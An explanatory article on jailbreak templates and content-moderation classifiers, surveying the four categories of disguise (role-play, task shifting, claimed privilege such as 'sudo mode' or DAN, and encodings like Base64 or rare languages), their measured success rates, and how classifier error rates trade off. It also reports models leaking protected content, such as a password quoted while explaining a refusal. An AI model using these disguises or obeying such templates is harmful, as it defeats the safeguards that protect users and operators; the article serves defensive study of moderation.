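# Jailbreak templates and content moderation: four ways of disguising a request, and what they do to classifiers

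## What do moderation classifiers do, and what is a jailbreak template?

A *jailbreak template* is a reusable piece of text with a slot for a request. People write these templates to get a language model, or the filter in front of it, to accept a request it would otherwise block. The filter is usually a *moderation classifier*, a system that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer chat models use these classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons, fraud or cyberattacks. Researchers who study content moderation sort jailbreak templates into four categories: pretending, attention shifting, privilege escalation and syntactic transformation.

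As a harmless example, a cookery school might run a chat assistant for its students. The assistant may talk about any recipe but must not reveal the secret dessert of the school's yearly competition, and some students will try hard to find out what it is.

### Two safeguards

A student's question is subject to two separate safeguards. First, developers have trained the *host model*, the chat model that writes the answers, to decline certain requests. Second, the school places a moderation classifier around the host model to check messages regardless of what the host model does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the trained refusals "model alignment" and the filtering "content moderation" in *Legilimens*.

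Large developers use both trained refusals and safety classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists them, along with later analysis of misuse, as layers of one defence. Trained refusals alone let many harmful requests through. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, its Astra model refused 91.5% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

A separate classifier is also quicker to repair. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, whereas an operator can retrain a classifier at any time. Anthropic describes such a repair in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In June 2026 the US government put export controls on the company's Fable 5 model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic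 trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to the model on July 1. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

A conversation can continue after a classifier flags a request. Anthropic passes a blocked Fable 5 request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and other services send flagged items to a human moderator.

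### What the classifier judges

*Input moderation* checks the prompt, *output moderation* checks the response, and *combined moderation* checks both. Wu and colleagues describe the tradeoffs of each. Input moderation can stop an unsafe prompt before the host model processes it, but it also blocks prompts that the host model would have handled well. For example, if a student asks the cookery assistant for the secret dessert, an input classifier blocks the prompt even if the assistant would have politely declined and offered a practice recipe. Output moderation lets that answer through, but the host model has to generate every response first. Combined moderation is the strictest of the three because it stops the service when either the prompt or the response looks unsafe.

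An output classifier judges the assistant's response, but it may receive either the response alone or the response together with the prompt, and this can change its verdict. For example, a student might tell the assistant to refer to every dessert by the name of a city, and provide a key. If the assistant replies "Lisbon", the reply looks harmless by itself, but a classifier that also receives the prompt can use the key to work out which dessert it means.

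In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in an earlier Anthropic system, whose output classifier received only the response. Testers got the host model to replace chemical names with harmless words or to answer in riddles. To fix this, the team used an *exchange classifier*, which checks the response in the context of the prompt while the host model is still writing it.

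### Kinds of classifier

The simplest classifiers are rules, either lists of keywords or regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. LLMGuard, one of the tools covered in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses regular expressions to find phone numbers and email addresses. Rules are fast and anyone can inspect them, but they fail on cases their author did not foresee. A rule that blocks the words "secret dessert" misses a question about "the mystery pudding" and also blocks a student who wants to invent a secret dessert for a birthday.

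Small trained classifiers learn the boundary from labelled examples instead. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a current example, checks for jailbreaks and for instructions injected into a prompt.

A *guard model* is a language model trained specifically for moderation. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 moderation systems in *BELLS-O*. On undisguised prompts, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, taking about a fifth of a second per prompt. Some guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, work from a written policy that the operator supplies. However, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

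A *general-purpose judge* is an ordinary chat model, such as GPT-5.4, instructed to say whether a text is harmful. It needs no special training, but it is slow. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, every general-purpose judge except one small model took more than half a second per item, while almost no specialised system did.

A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is not the text but the host model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Because the host model produces these numbers anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of its probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing the same job, and Google now runs such probes in its Gemini models. The method requires access to the host model's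 internals, so a school that rents its assistant over the internet could not add a probe itself.

### Templates and wrapped prompts

Kim, Na and Choi (2025), in *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts*, define a template as a function. If T is a template and q is a request, then T(q) is the *wrapped prompt* that the attacker sends. In the simplest case, T is a block of text with a marked gap for the request. Piet and colleagues call the text the exploit and the request the payload. They note that users of JailbreakChat, a website that collected templates in 2023, replaced the placeholder with their request and changed nothing else. The notation also covers templates that alter the request, such as by turning each letter into a number.

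At the cookery school, q might be "What is the secret dessert?" and T might be a few lines of a play in which a pastry chef answers a colleague's question. The student pastes q into the colleague's line. Any T can be combined with any q, so 20 templates and 50 requests give 1,000 wrapped prompts, which makes templates convenient for both attackers and testers.

The request in the slot can be harmless. For example, the colleague in the play could ask how long to whisk egg whites. Waibl and colleagues label such a prompt harmless because a moderation classifier should detect harmful intent rather than a suspicious form. This choice greatly affects scoring. A classifier that flags every scene from a play will catch every student who uses that template to ask about the dessert, and it will score very well unless the test also includes harmless scenes, such as the one about egg whites.

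Wang and colleagues state exactly when an attack succeeds. Let P be the prompt, R the host model's response and G the harmful goal. For a classifier that inspects the prompt, the condition is:

classifier allows P **and** R fulfils G

For a classifier that inspects the response, R replaces P in the first half. Both halves must hold, so the same text has to get past the classifier and the host model's training. If a tester sends 100 wrapped prompts asking for the dessert, the input classifier might allow 30, and the host model might reveal the secret in 12 of those. The classifier has then missed 30% of the attacks, but the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the host model produces the forbidden content, is 12%. If a paper reports only one of these figures, readers can't work out the other from it.

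The second half of the condition also matters in practice, because a heavy disguise can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, using two attacks that scatter a request in fragments and obscure the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way may therefore get a wrong recipe. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

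Templates are mostly *static* attacks: the attacker fixes the text without using the target's replies. In a *dynamic* attack, as Wu and colleagues use the word, the attacker studies each reply and refines the next prompt accordingly. A student who copies the play scene from a forum is making a static attack, and one who rewrites the scene after every refusal is making a dynamic one. (Kim and colleagues use "dynamic template" more loosely, for wording that a language model or an automatic method composes around each request.)

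The distinction affects what a test can show. Prompts refined against one host model partly reflect that model's weaknesses, so Waibl and colleagues leave them out when they compare classifiers. Static templates allow a fairer comparison, but they are easier for classifiers to handle. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Counting the errors

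A moderation classifier's *false negative rate* is the share of unsafe items it labels safe, and its *false positive rate* is the share of safe items it labels unsafe. In *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a trained safety classifier, typical false positives were prompts that used "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively, or that raised a sensitive subject in order to learn about it. Some of the classifier's apparent errors were arguably mistakes in the test set, where people had labeled unsafe prompts as safe.

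Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent people. Developers disagree about where to set it, or at least face different risks. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when choosing theirs. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead deliberately blocked many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. This had drawbacks, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

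Judging a classifier therefore requires both error rates, which overall accuracy can obscure. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared a safety classifier with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but with the false positive rate held at 1%, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

Even a false positive rate of 1% is a bigger problem than it sounds, because harmful prompts are rare. If a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% will catch 900 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones.

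| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, yet only 900 of its 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. Statisticians call this share the *precision*. If π is the proportion of prompts that are harmful, and FNR and FPR are the two error rates, then

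precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

The same classifier would have a precision of about 99% on a test set where half the prompts are harmful, because precision depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the classifier.

Real systems show the same drop. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. Its detector for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) had a precision of 95.7% on an evenly balanced English test set. If only 1% of messages were harmful, its precision would be 8.3% by a cautious estimate that takes the pessimistic end of each margin of error.

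A much lower false positive rate would fix this. At 0.05%, the classifier in the table would flag about 500 harmless prompts instead of 9,990, and about 64% of its flags would be correct. Such a rate is achievable for a narrow task. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of all production traffic.

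Suppose a template spreads among attackers and pushes the false negative rate in the table from 10% to 50%. The classifier now catches 500 harmful prompts instead of 900, but the total number of flags falls only from 10,890 to 10,490. An operator watching the number of flags would hardly notice. To detect the change, somebody has to test the classifier on disguised requests whose correct labels are known.

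## Where do the four categories come from?

Three of the four categories come from a 2023 study of prompts people wrote to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. The fourth, syntactic transformation, comes from a 2024 paper on moderation classifiers. Nobody designed the four as a set, which explains some of their overlaps and gaps.

### Ten patterns from 78 prompts

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues built a classification of jailbreaks from examples because they found no existing one. Between February 11 and April 27, 2023, they went through the prompts on JailbreakChat and kept the 78 written specifically to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

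The researchers used *open coding*, a method of labelling material without a final list of categories and revising the list along the way. Three of them started from eight patterns in a guide on the website Learn Prompting. Each labelled the prompts alone, and then they met to discuss where they differed. They merged some patterns, added others and relabelled the prompts until they agreed. This produced ten patterns, which they grouped into three types by the intention behind the prompt.

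| Type | Pattern | What the prompt does | Prompts (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Pretending | Character role play | Asks the model to adopt a persona | 70 |
| | Assumed responsibility | Tells the model to assume responsibility | 62 |
| | Research experiment | Imitates a scientific experiment | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation | Asks the model to continue a text | 3 |
| | Logical reasoning | Sets a reasoning task | 2 |
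| | Program execution | Asks the model to run a program | 2 |
| | Translation | Asks for a translation | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | Superior model | Invokes a more powerful model | 10 |
| | Sudo mode | Invokes a mode with administrator rights | 2 |
| | Simulate jailbreaking | Acts out the process of a jailbreak | 2 |

The last column is the number of test runs in each area of forbidden content divided by 25, because Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 25 times per area. Character role play, for example, had 1,750 runs per area, which makes 70 prompts. The column adds up to 156, so the average prompt had two patterns.

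Pretending appeared in 97.44% of the prompts (76 of 78), privilege escalation in 17.96% (14) and attention shifting in 6.41% (5). These shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt could belong to several types. Of the 76 pretending prompts, 59 belonged to no other type, 13 also used privilege escalation and 4 also used attention shifting.

Only two prompts did not involve pretending. One asked ChatGPT to guess the output of a short computer program that contained the question, and the other asked it to simulate a developer mode. Even these are borderline, since the first opens by asking the model to imagine the program.

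Liu and colleagues think pretending is so common partly because it is easy. At the cookery school, any student can write a scene from a play, but a translation trick requires knowing two languages, and a "sudo" prompt requires some knowledge of computing. ("Sudo" is a command that lets a user act as a computer's administrator.) People also already knew that pretending worked, so they added it to their other tricks.

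The percentages describe one website over eleven weeks, and some patterns rest on very little evidence. Translation, for example, is on the list because of a single prompt. The paper acknowledges that its scheme covers only known prompts, and it calls for a taxonomy built from the top down, which could also cover jailbreaks nobody has written yet. It suggests borrowing from how security researchers classify malware.

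### Sorting by level of language

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, did work from the top down, but they borrowed from linguistics. In their view, earlier lists of techniques were often ad hoc. Because a jailbreak exploits language, they sorted techniques by the level of language that matters most to the trick:

- *Orthographic* techniques change the script, spelling or encoding. For example, a student might replace some letters of "secret dessert" with digits.
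- *Lexical* techniques rely on particular words or strings, including nonsense strings that researchers find by automatic search.
- *Morpho-syntactic* techniques use the structure of a text. For example, a student might begin a sentence about the dessert and leave the assistant to finish it.
- *Semantic* techniques work mainly through literal meaning, such as a plain order to ignore the school's instructions.
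- *Pragmatic* techniques depend on what a text means in context. Role-play belongs here, and so do persuasion and pleading.

One prompt can use several levels. For example, a student might order the assistant to forget its rules (semantic), tell it to imagine being the pastry chef (pragmatic) and then leave a sentence for it to complete (morpho-syntactic).

Rao and colleagues also distinguish the technique from the *intent*, meaning the harm the attacker wants to cause. They list three broad intents: leaking information, producing content the developers forbid, and making the system worse at its job. Any technique can serve any intent. For example, a student could use the play to learn the secret dessert, to get an insulting recipe or to stop the assistant from answering. The four categories describe only the technique, so even the harmless scene about egg whites counts as pretending.

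The third intent makes Rao and colleagues' idea of a jailbreak unusually broad. In one of their examples, a developer tells a model to translate English sentences into Spanish, and a user enters a sentence asking for the Hindi translation of "Hello". The model should translate that whole sentence into Spanish. If it answers in Hindi, they count this as a jailbreak, even though the exchange contains nothing that a moderation classifier should flag.

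They believe their five levels cover every possible technique, as long as the attacker has no access to the model's parameters. This may be right, but the levels are so broad that they separate some techniques poorly. Role-play, emotional pleading and disguising one task as another all count as pragmatic, although a developer might need different training examples for each.

### The fourth category and its name

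None of the ten patterns from JailbreakChat covers encoded text. This is a serious gap for anyone testing filters, because encoding hides words from keyword rules.

When they tested their own moderation classifier, Wu and colleagues divided jailbreaks into two groups, drawing on several earlier taxonomies. *Semantic transformations*, which manipulate a prompt's meaning, comprise pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. *Syntactic transformations*, the fourth category, change a prompt's form but not its meaning. The researchers then built a test set from templates of all four kinds found on the internet, so the categories came to be used for reporting how classifiers perform.

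They give three examples of syntactic transformation:

- String splicing cuts a text into pieces that the model has to join, such as "des" and "sert".
- Common encodings rewrite the text by a public rule. Base64, for example, represents any data with 64 ordinary characters.
- Simple encryption replaces the letters according to a key, for instance by moving each one three places along the alphabet.

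"Syntactic" is a loose name for these. In linguistics, syntax is the way words combine into sentences, so turning "Who baked the cake?" into "By whom was the cake baked?" is a syntactic change. Base64, by contrast, keeps every word in its place and changes only the characters that represent it. The name fits better in programmers' looser sense, where syntax is the form of a text and semantics is its meaning.

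Rao and colleagues classify all three examples (Base64, a simple letter-shifting cipher and the splitting of a request into pieces) as orthographic. Wu and colleagues also use the word "orthographic" when they first mention Base64, but switch to "syntactic" when they set out the categories.

The two papers classify the unfinished sentence differently, which can easily mislead a reader who moves between them. In one, it is the main example of the morpho-syntactic level. In the four-way scheme, it is text continuation, a type of attention shifting.

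### Templates that fit several categories

A single template can fit several categories, partly because their definitions use different criteria. Pretending and attention shifting depend on whether the setting and the apparent task change. Privilege escalation depends on what the prompt claims about the restrictions, and syntactic transformation depends on how the request is written.

It is also easy to combine templates on purpose. Let P be a template that puts a request q into a play, and E one that encodes it. Then P(E(q)) is a play in which a character makes the request in code, so it belongs to both the pretending and syntactic transformation categories.

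The best-known jailbreak shows how much the label can depend on who assigns it. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, is a family of prompts that became popular on Reddit and ask ChatGPT to act as an AI without restrictions. Wu and colleagues classify it as privilege escalation. Rao and colleagues classify it as "cognitive hacking", a pragmatic technique in which the prompt creates a situation that seems to justify the answer. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) treats cognitive hacking as equivalent to pretending, but describes DAN as a mixture of fiction and conflicting goals.

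All of these labels are reasonable. The DAN prompt counts as pretending because DAN is a character, and as privilege escalation because the character's main trait is that the rules don't apply to it. Of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts from JailbreakChat, 13 also used pretending.

The choice of category affects test results. If a researcher files DAN under privilege escalation, a classifier's error rate for that category partly measures how well it handles role-play. Two papers could report different error rates for the same category just because they sort the templates differently.

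Translation causes a different problem because the word covers two tricks. Liu and colleagues count it as attention shifting because their one example gives the model a translation task. An attacker can also ask the forbidden question directly in another language. Giarrusso and colleagues treat this as a form of encoding when the language has little training data, and Waibl and colleagues likewise list it as obfuscation.

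The category depends on whether the apparent task has changed. If a student asks for the secret dessert in Zulu, only the form is different, because the task is still to answer a question. Asking the assistant to translate a menu and fill in the missing dessert changes the task. A student could also change both the form and the task by writing the menu in Zulu.

Even the first trick fits the definition of syntactic transformation only if the translation keeps the meaning. Waibl and colleagues had a language model translate 720 requests into such languages, and 74 of them still failed a quality check after five attempts.

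### Newer taxonomies and what the four leave out

More recent taxonomies classify jailbreaks differently. Giarrusso and colleagues combined earlier lists with evidence from a competition in which 48 master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Their taxonomy has seven families, one for each main way of getting past the safeguards.

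Waibl and colleagues compared classifiers on 13 techniques, which they sorted into three groups by how a tester produces the prompts. A tester can do most of the obfuscation with short scripts, but needs a language model to invent a scenario for the psychological techniques. The table shows roughly where the four categories would fit in each taxonomy.

| Category | Closest of the seven families | Closest of the three groups |
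|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Cognitive and psychological hacking (role-play, hypothetical framing, nested scenes) |
| Attention shifting | Cognitive overload and attention misalignment; part of goal conflict | Semantic and structural manipulation (requests placed among harmless questions and answers) |
| Privilege escalation | Privilege escalation | None; the nearest techniques are an authoritative tone (psychological hacking) and text laid out like a policy file (obfuscation) |
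| Syntactic transformation | Encoding and obfuscation | Language and symbol obfuscation (encodings, rare languages, pictures made of characters, broken-up words) |
| No clear place | Persuasion; data poisoning; part of goal conflict | Urgency and social pressure (psychological hacking); nonsense suffixes (obfuscation) |

Categories with similar names can contain different prompts. Ten of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts from JailbreakChat invoked a superior model, but Giarrusso and colleagues treat superior AI characters as a kind of role-play. They also move assumed responsibility, which appeared in 62 of the 78 prompts, out of the pretending category and into *goal conflict*. Prompts in this family give the model aims at odds with its safety training.

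Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the students' conversations, compared with 97% for pretending on JailbreakChat. The new definitions explain little of this difference, since 70 of the 78 older prompts used character role play. The attackers, their tasks and the target model also differed, so the 97% is a poor guide to how often people pretend elsewhere.

The four categories also miss some common attacks. The clearest case is persuasion, which appeared in 250 of the 1,364 conversations, or 18%. Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish six kinds of persuasion, including appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency. For example, a student might write that a sick grandmother's last wish is to taste the secret dessert. This message doesn't invent a new setting or task, claim that the rules have changed, or disguise the words.

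The four categories also leave out multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker spreads the request over several messages that each look innocent. A student could ask which ingredients the school has ordered, then which of them need chilling, and finally what a good cook would make from them. The categories don't cover this because they describe a single text with a slot for the request, and here no single message contains the request. Giarrusso and colleagues put these gradual attacks under *data poisoning*, together with false premises and long series of examples in which a model gives forbidden answers. The whole family appeared in 198 conversations, or 15%.

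A plain order to ignore earlier instructions is harder to categorize. It resembles privilege escalation, but it doesn't claim that anyone has lifted the restrictions. Among the competition's attacks that combined techniques, it was the second most common technique, after role-play.

Some of these gaps are deliberate, and newer tests share them. Waibl and colleagues include persuasion but leave out multi-turn attacks. A classifier could therefore do well on all four categories, or on all 13 techniques, and still miss an attack spread over several turns.

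A longer list of categories doesn't make templates easy to sort, either. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques used in 91 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak. On average, it found 22% of the technique families that human labellers had marked, and 26% when it could consult the taxonomy. The taxonomy helped more with the simpler task of recognising a jailbreak attempt, raising GPT-5's detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. But every conversation was an attack, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, which the taxonomy may also have increased.

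## How does each kind of template disguise a request?

Every disguise leaves part of the request intact, because the host model must still be able to interpret it. A student can write a play around the question about the secret dessert, which leaves the question in plain words, or encode it, which hides the words but keeps the meaning. A moderation classifier has to work from whatever part the attacker leaves intact.

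### The parts of a template

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the three templates with the most votes on JailbreakChat averaged more than 670 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its test questions averaged about 15 tokens, so a question inside one of these templates makes up only about 2% of the prompt.

To find out what fills the rest, Feng, Chen and colleagues (*JailbreakLens*, 2024) took the templates that Liu and colleagues had gathered, split them into sentences and labelled each one by its function. They identified eight parts.

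| Part | What it does | At the cookery school |
|---|---|---|
| Scene introduction | Gives the background | The conversation takes place in a restaurant kitchen |
| Subject characteristic | Describes a character | The pastry chef loves to gossip |
| Task operation | Sets actions or rules | The assistant must speak as the chef |
| Output specification | Fixes the content and format of the reply | The reply should be one line of dialogue |
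| Output constraint | Rules out certain content | The chef never apologises |
| Dialogue example | Shows a sample reply | The chef chats about bread |
| Requirement reminder | Repeats an earlier rule | The assistant must stay in character |
| Question placeholder | Holds the request | The colleague's question goes here |

An output constraint looks like a rule about style, but its purpose is to make refusal harder. Models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases, so an assistant that obeys a user's instruction not to apologise or say it can't help has few ways left to refuse. Feng and colleagues therefore separate the output constraint from the output specification, which only describes the reply the attacker wants.

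Different patterns use different mixes of parts. In role-play templates, 208 of 530 sentences (39%) describe the character, compared with 34 of 51 (67%) in templates that simulate a jailbreak. In the most common patterns, most of these sentences describe somebody free of ethics and responsibility. In text continuation templates, 9 of 14 sentences set the task and none describes a character. These are counts of sentences, so a few long templates can dominate them.

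### Pretending

A pretending template changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the request. Liu and colleagues give the example of a role-playing game, in which the user still wants an answer to the same question and the model can still recognise it as a question.

The three patterns in this category change the setting in different ways:

- In *character role play*, the student casts the assistant as the pastry chef and asks about the dessert as a colleague.
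- In *assumed responsibility*, the student puts the assistant in charge of the competition and says that the job includes answering every question.
- In *research experiment*, the student presents the question as one step in a study of how well chefs remember recipes.

The character doesn't have to be human. In the combined attacks from the Rome competition, Giarrusso and colleagues counted 331 uses of role-play, and 240 of them cast the model as a fictional AI.

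A classifier that reads the prompt gets the whole request in ordinary words, and even a simple rule against the phrase "secret dessert" would match it. The surrounding play makes the prompt hard to classify, because people also write innocent plays about chefs with secrets. The classifier has to judge whether the answer would be just as useful outside the play. It would be if the chef named the real dessert instead of an invented one, because the student would then have the secret.

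Fiction also makes replies hard to judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests into DeepInception, a science-fiction template with layers of nested scenes, and sent them to three small open models. The success rate was 66% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 37% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the answers were, and 0% when a trained classifier judged them.

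### Attention shifting

In attention shifting, the attacker changes the apparent task as well as the setting. The student now seems to want only help with a piece of writing or a puzzle, but still hopes to find the same information in the result. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may reveal a forbidden answer this way without detecting that it has done so.

There are four patterns:

- In *text continuation*, the student writes the start of a newspaper report on the competition and breaks off just before the name of the dessert.
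- In *logical reasoning*, the student sets a puzzle whose solution is the dessert.
- In *program execution*, the student puts the question into a short computer program and asks what the program would print.
- In *translation*, the student asks for a menu in another language, with the missing dessert filled in.

OpenAI and Anthropic used a similar trick when they ran their safety tests on each other's models in summer 2025. In one test, the model had to protect a password, much as the cookery assistant protects the dessert (OpenAI, 2025). One prompt asked for a summary as a poem whose first letters would spell the password. Claude Opus 4 wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom" instead. Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got perfect scores on this set of prompts. But in another case, Opus 4 recognised an attack in its reasoning and then quoted the password while explaining its reply.

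The input here may contain only an ordinary task with a gap in it, and no question. To catch the attack, an input classifier has to predict what will fill the gap. An output classifier can catch it more easily, because the finished report or menu contains the dessert's name.

The new task may also be legitimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.868 on a set of difficult conversations involving hate, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A moderator, for example, may need a hateful message translated. A classifier that flags every translation of forbidden material would therefore flag some that OpenAI allows.

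### Privilege escalation

In privilege escalation, the attacker leaves the question and the task unchanged and makes a claim about the rules. In computer security, the term means gaining rights that the system did not grant. Liu and colleagues use it for templates that try to make the model break its restrictions openly instead of finding a way around them. Once the claim works, the attacker can ask any forbidden question directly, so the template need not mention the subject of the request.

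At the cookery school, the three patterns might look like this:

- In *superior model*, the student describes a newer assistant that may reveal everything, and asks what it would say about the dessert.
- In *sudo mode*, the student announces that a maintenance mode for staff is now on.
- In *simulate jailbreaking*, the student asks the assistant to act out the removal of its restrictions, and then puts the question.

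Typing "sudo" in a chat doesn't give the user new rights, as the real command does. Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. In the order OpenAI describes, built-in rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's messages. A student's message about a maintenance mode should still rank last, because the student is a user.

The request appears in plain words, next to a claim the classifier can't check from the text. The writer might really be a teacher who is allowed to know the dessert. But the claim is itself a clue, because ordinary students seldom mention developer modes or unrestricted assistants when they ask about recipes.

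### Syntactic transformation

Syntactic transformation changes only the written form. The setting, the task and the meaning stay as they were. The three kinds that Wu and colleagues list are easy to show on the word "cake":

- String splicing gives "ca" and "ke", with an instruction to join them.
- Base64 gives "Y2FrZQ==".
- Moving each letter three places gives "fdnh".

The student would transform the whole question in this way and ask the assistant to decode and answer it. A classifier that can't decode the text can't detect any of the original words. It can use only the message's odd appearance and the instruction to decode it, and programmers send Base64 for innocent reasons every day.

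The host model also has to decode the request, so this category depends unusually heavily on the model's ability. Chu and colleagues tried Base64 on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, some of them mild. It succeeded in 49% of cases on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in at most 15% on the other seven. On Vicuna, a small open model, encoding the questions lowered the success rate from 52% to 15%.

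Requests in rare languages show the same dependence. Questions in Zulu succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but at most 21% on Vicuna, PaLM 2, ChatGLM3 and three Llama models. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI noticed that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests in languages such as Guarani, apparently because they didn't understand them. This protection may disappear as models learn more languages.

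A model can also misread the task. Nguyen and colleagues translated their 50 requests into four rare languages, including Zulu and Guarani. When they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases, the highest rate of the eight attacks tested. When a language model checked whether the replies answered the request, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

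### How well templates worked in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested their 78 templates on the two models then behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They took eight areas of forbidden use from OpenAI's policy, such as fraud and adult content, and wrote five questions for each. They then put every question into every template and sent each wrapped prompt five times to each model, because a model's reply can vary from one attempt to the next:

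40 questions × 78 templates × 5 rounds × 2 models = 31,200 queries

The researchers judged the replies by hand. Their published averages are too high because two of the eight areas had no working restrictions. Both models answered every question about political campaigning and high-risk government decisions when it was wrapped in a template, and GPT-4 answered them all even without one. Liu and colleagues noticed this and drew no conclusions about those two areas, but they left them in the averages. The table gives totals recalculated from their counts.

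| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All eight areas | 13,603 of 15,600 (87.2%) | 11,638 of 15,600 (74.6%) |
| Six restricted areas | 9,703 of 11,700 (82.9%) | 7,738 of 11,700 (66.1%) |

The paper's text also mistakenly gives GPT-4's average success rate as 87.2%, which is the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo by the paper's own counts.

Leaving out the unrestricted areas makes the effect of the templates look larger. Without a template, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers in 58 of 200 attempts (29%), but 50 of those came from the two unrestricted areas. In the other six areas, it did so in 8 of 150 attempts (about 5%). Templates raised that rate to 66%.

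Liu and colleagues also give success rates for each pattern. They don't say which model these rates are for, but it must be GPT-3.5-Turbo, because role-play templates alone had 1,519 successes on adult content, more than the 1,354 that all 78 templates together had on GPT-4.

| Pattern | Category | Templates | All eight areas | Six restricted areas |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulate jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
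| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | Pretending | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | Attention shifting | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | Pretending | 62 | 88.0% | 84.1% |
| Character role play | Pretending | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | Attention shifting | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
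| Logical reasoning | Attention shifting | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | Attention shifting | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

This is weak evidence for ranking the patterns, because the role-play figure combines 70 templates and the translation figure comes from only one. Repeating a query five times shows how consistently the model responds to that template, but not how it would respond to another translation template.

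The average success rate of 62% for logical reasoning is misleading because its two templates performed very differently. One succeeded in all five attempts at each of the 30 restricted questions, while the other succeeded in an average of 1.2 of the five.

The patterns also overlap. Liu and colleagues attribute the success of simulated jailbreaks and superior models partly to the high level of access they claim and partly to their combination with pretending. Almost all the privilege-escalation templates also involved pretending, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

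The low rate for program execution has a clearer cause. ChatGPT sometimes explained what the program did instead of answering the question inside it. If an attacker disguises the task too well, the model can end up doing only the decoy task.

Even in 2023, the exact wording of a template greatly affected how often it worked. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of DAN, the prompt for an AI without restrictions. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and DAN 9.0 in all 200, although their recorded dates are only nine days apart. Excluding the 50 attempts in unrestricted areas, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150, or 29%. The researchers think that OpenAI had started to block the older versions and that users had rewritten the prompt in response.

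### How fixed templates fare against recent models

Old templates kept working on some models long after others had started refusing them. Chu and colleagues tested AIM, a role-play template from JailbreakChat whose name stands for "always intelligent and Machiavellian". It succeeded on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5, 62% with GPT-4 and 100% with DeepSeek-V3, but never with the small Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models they tested.

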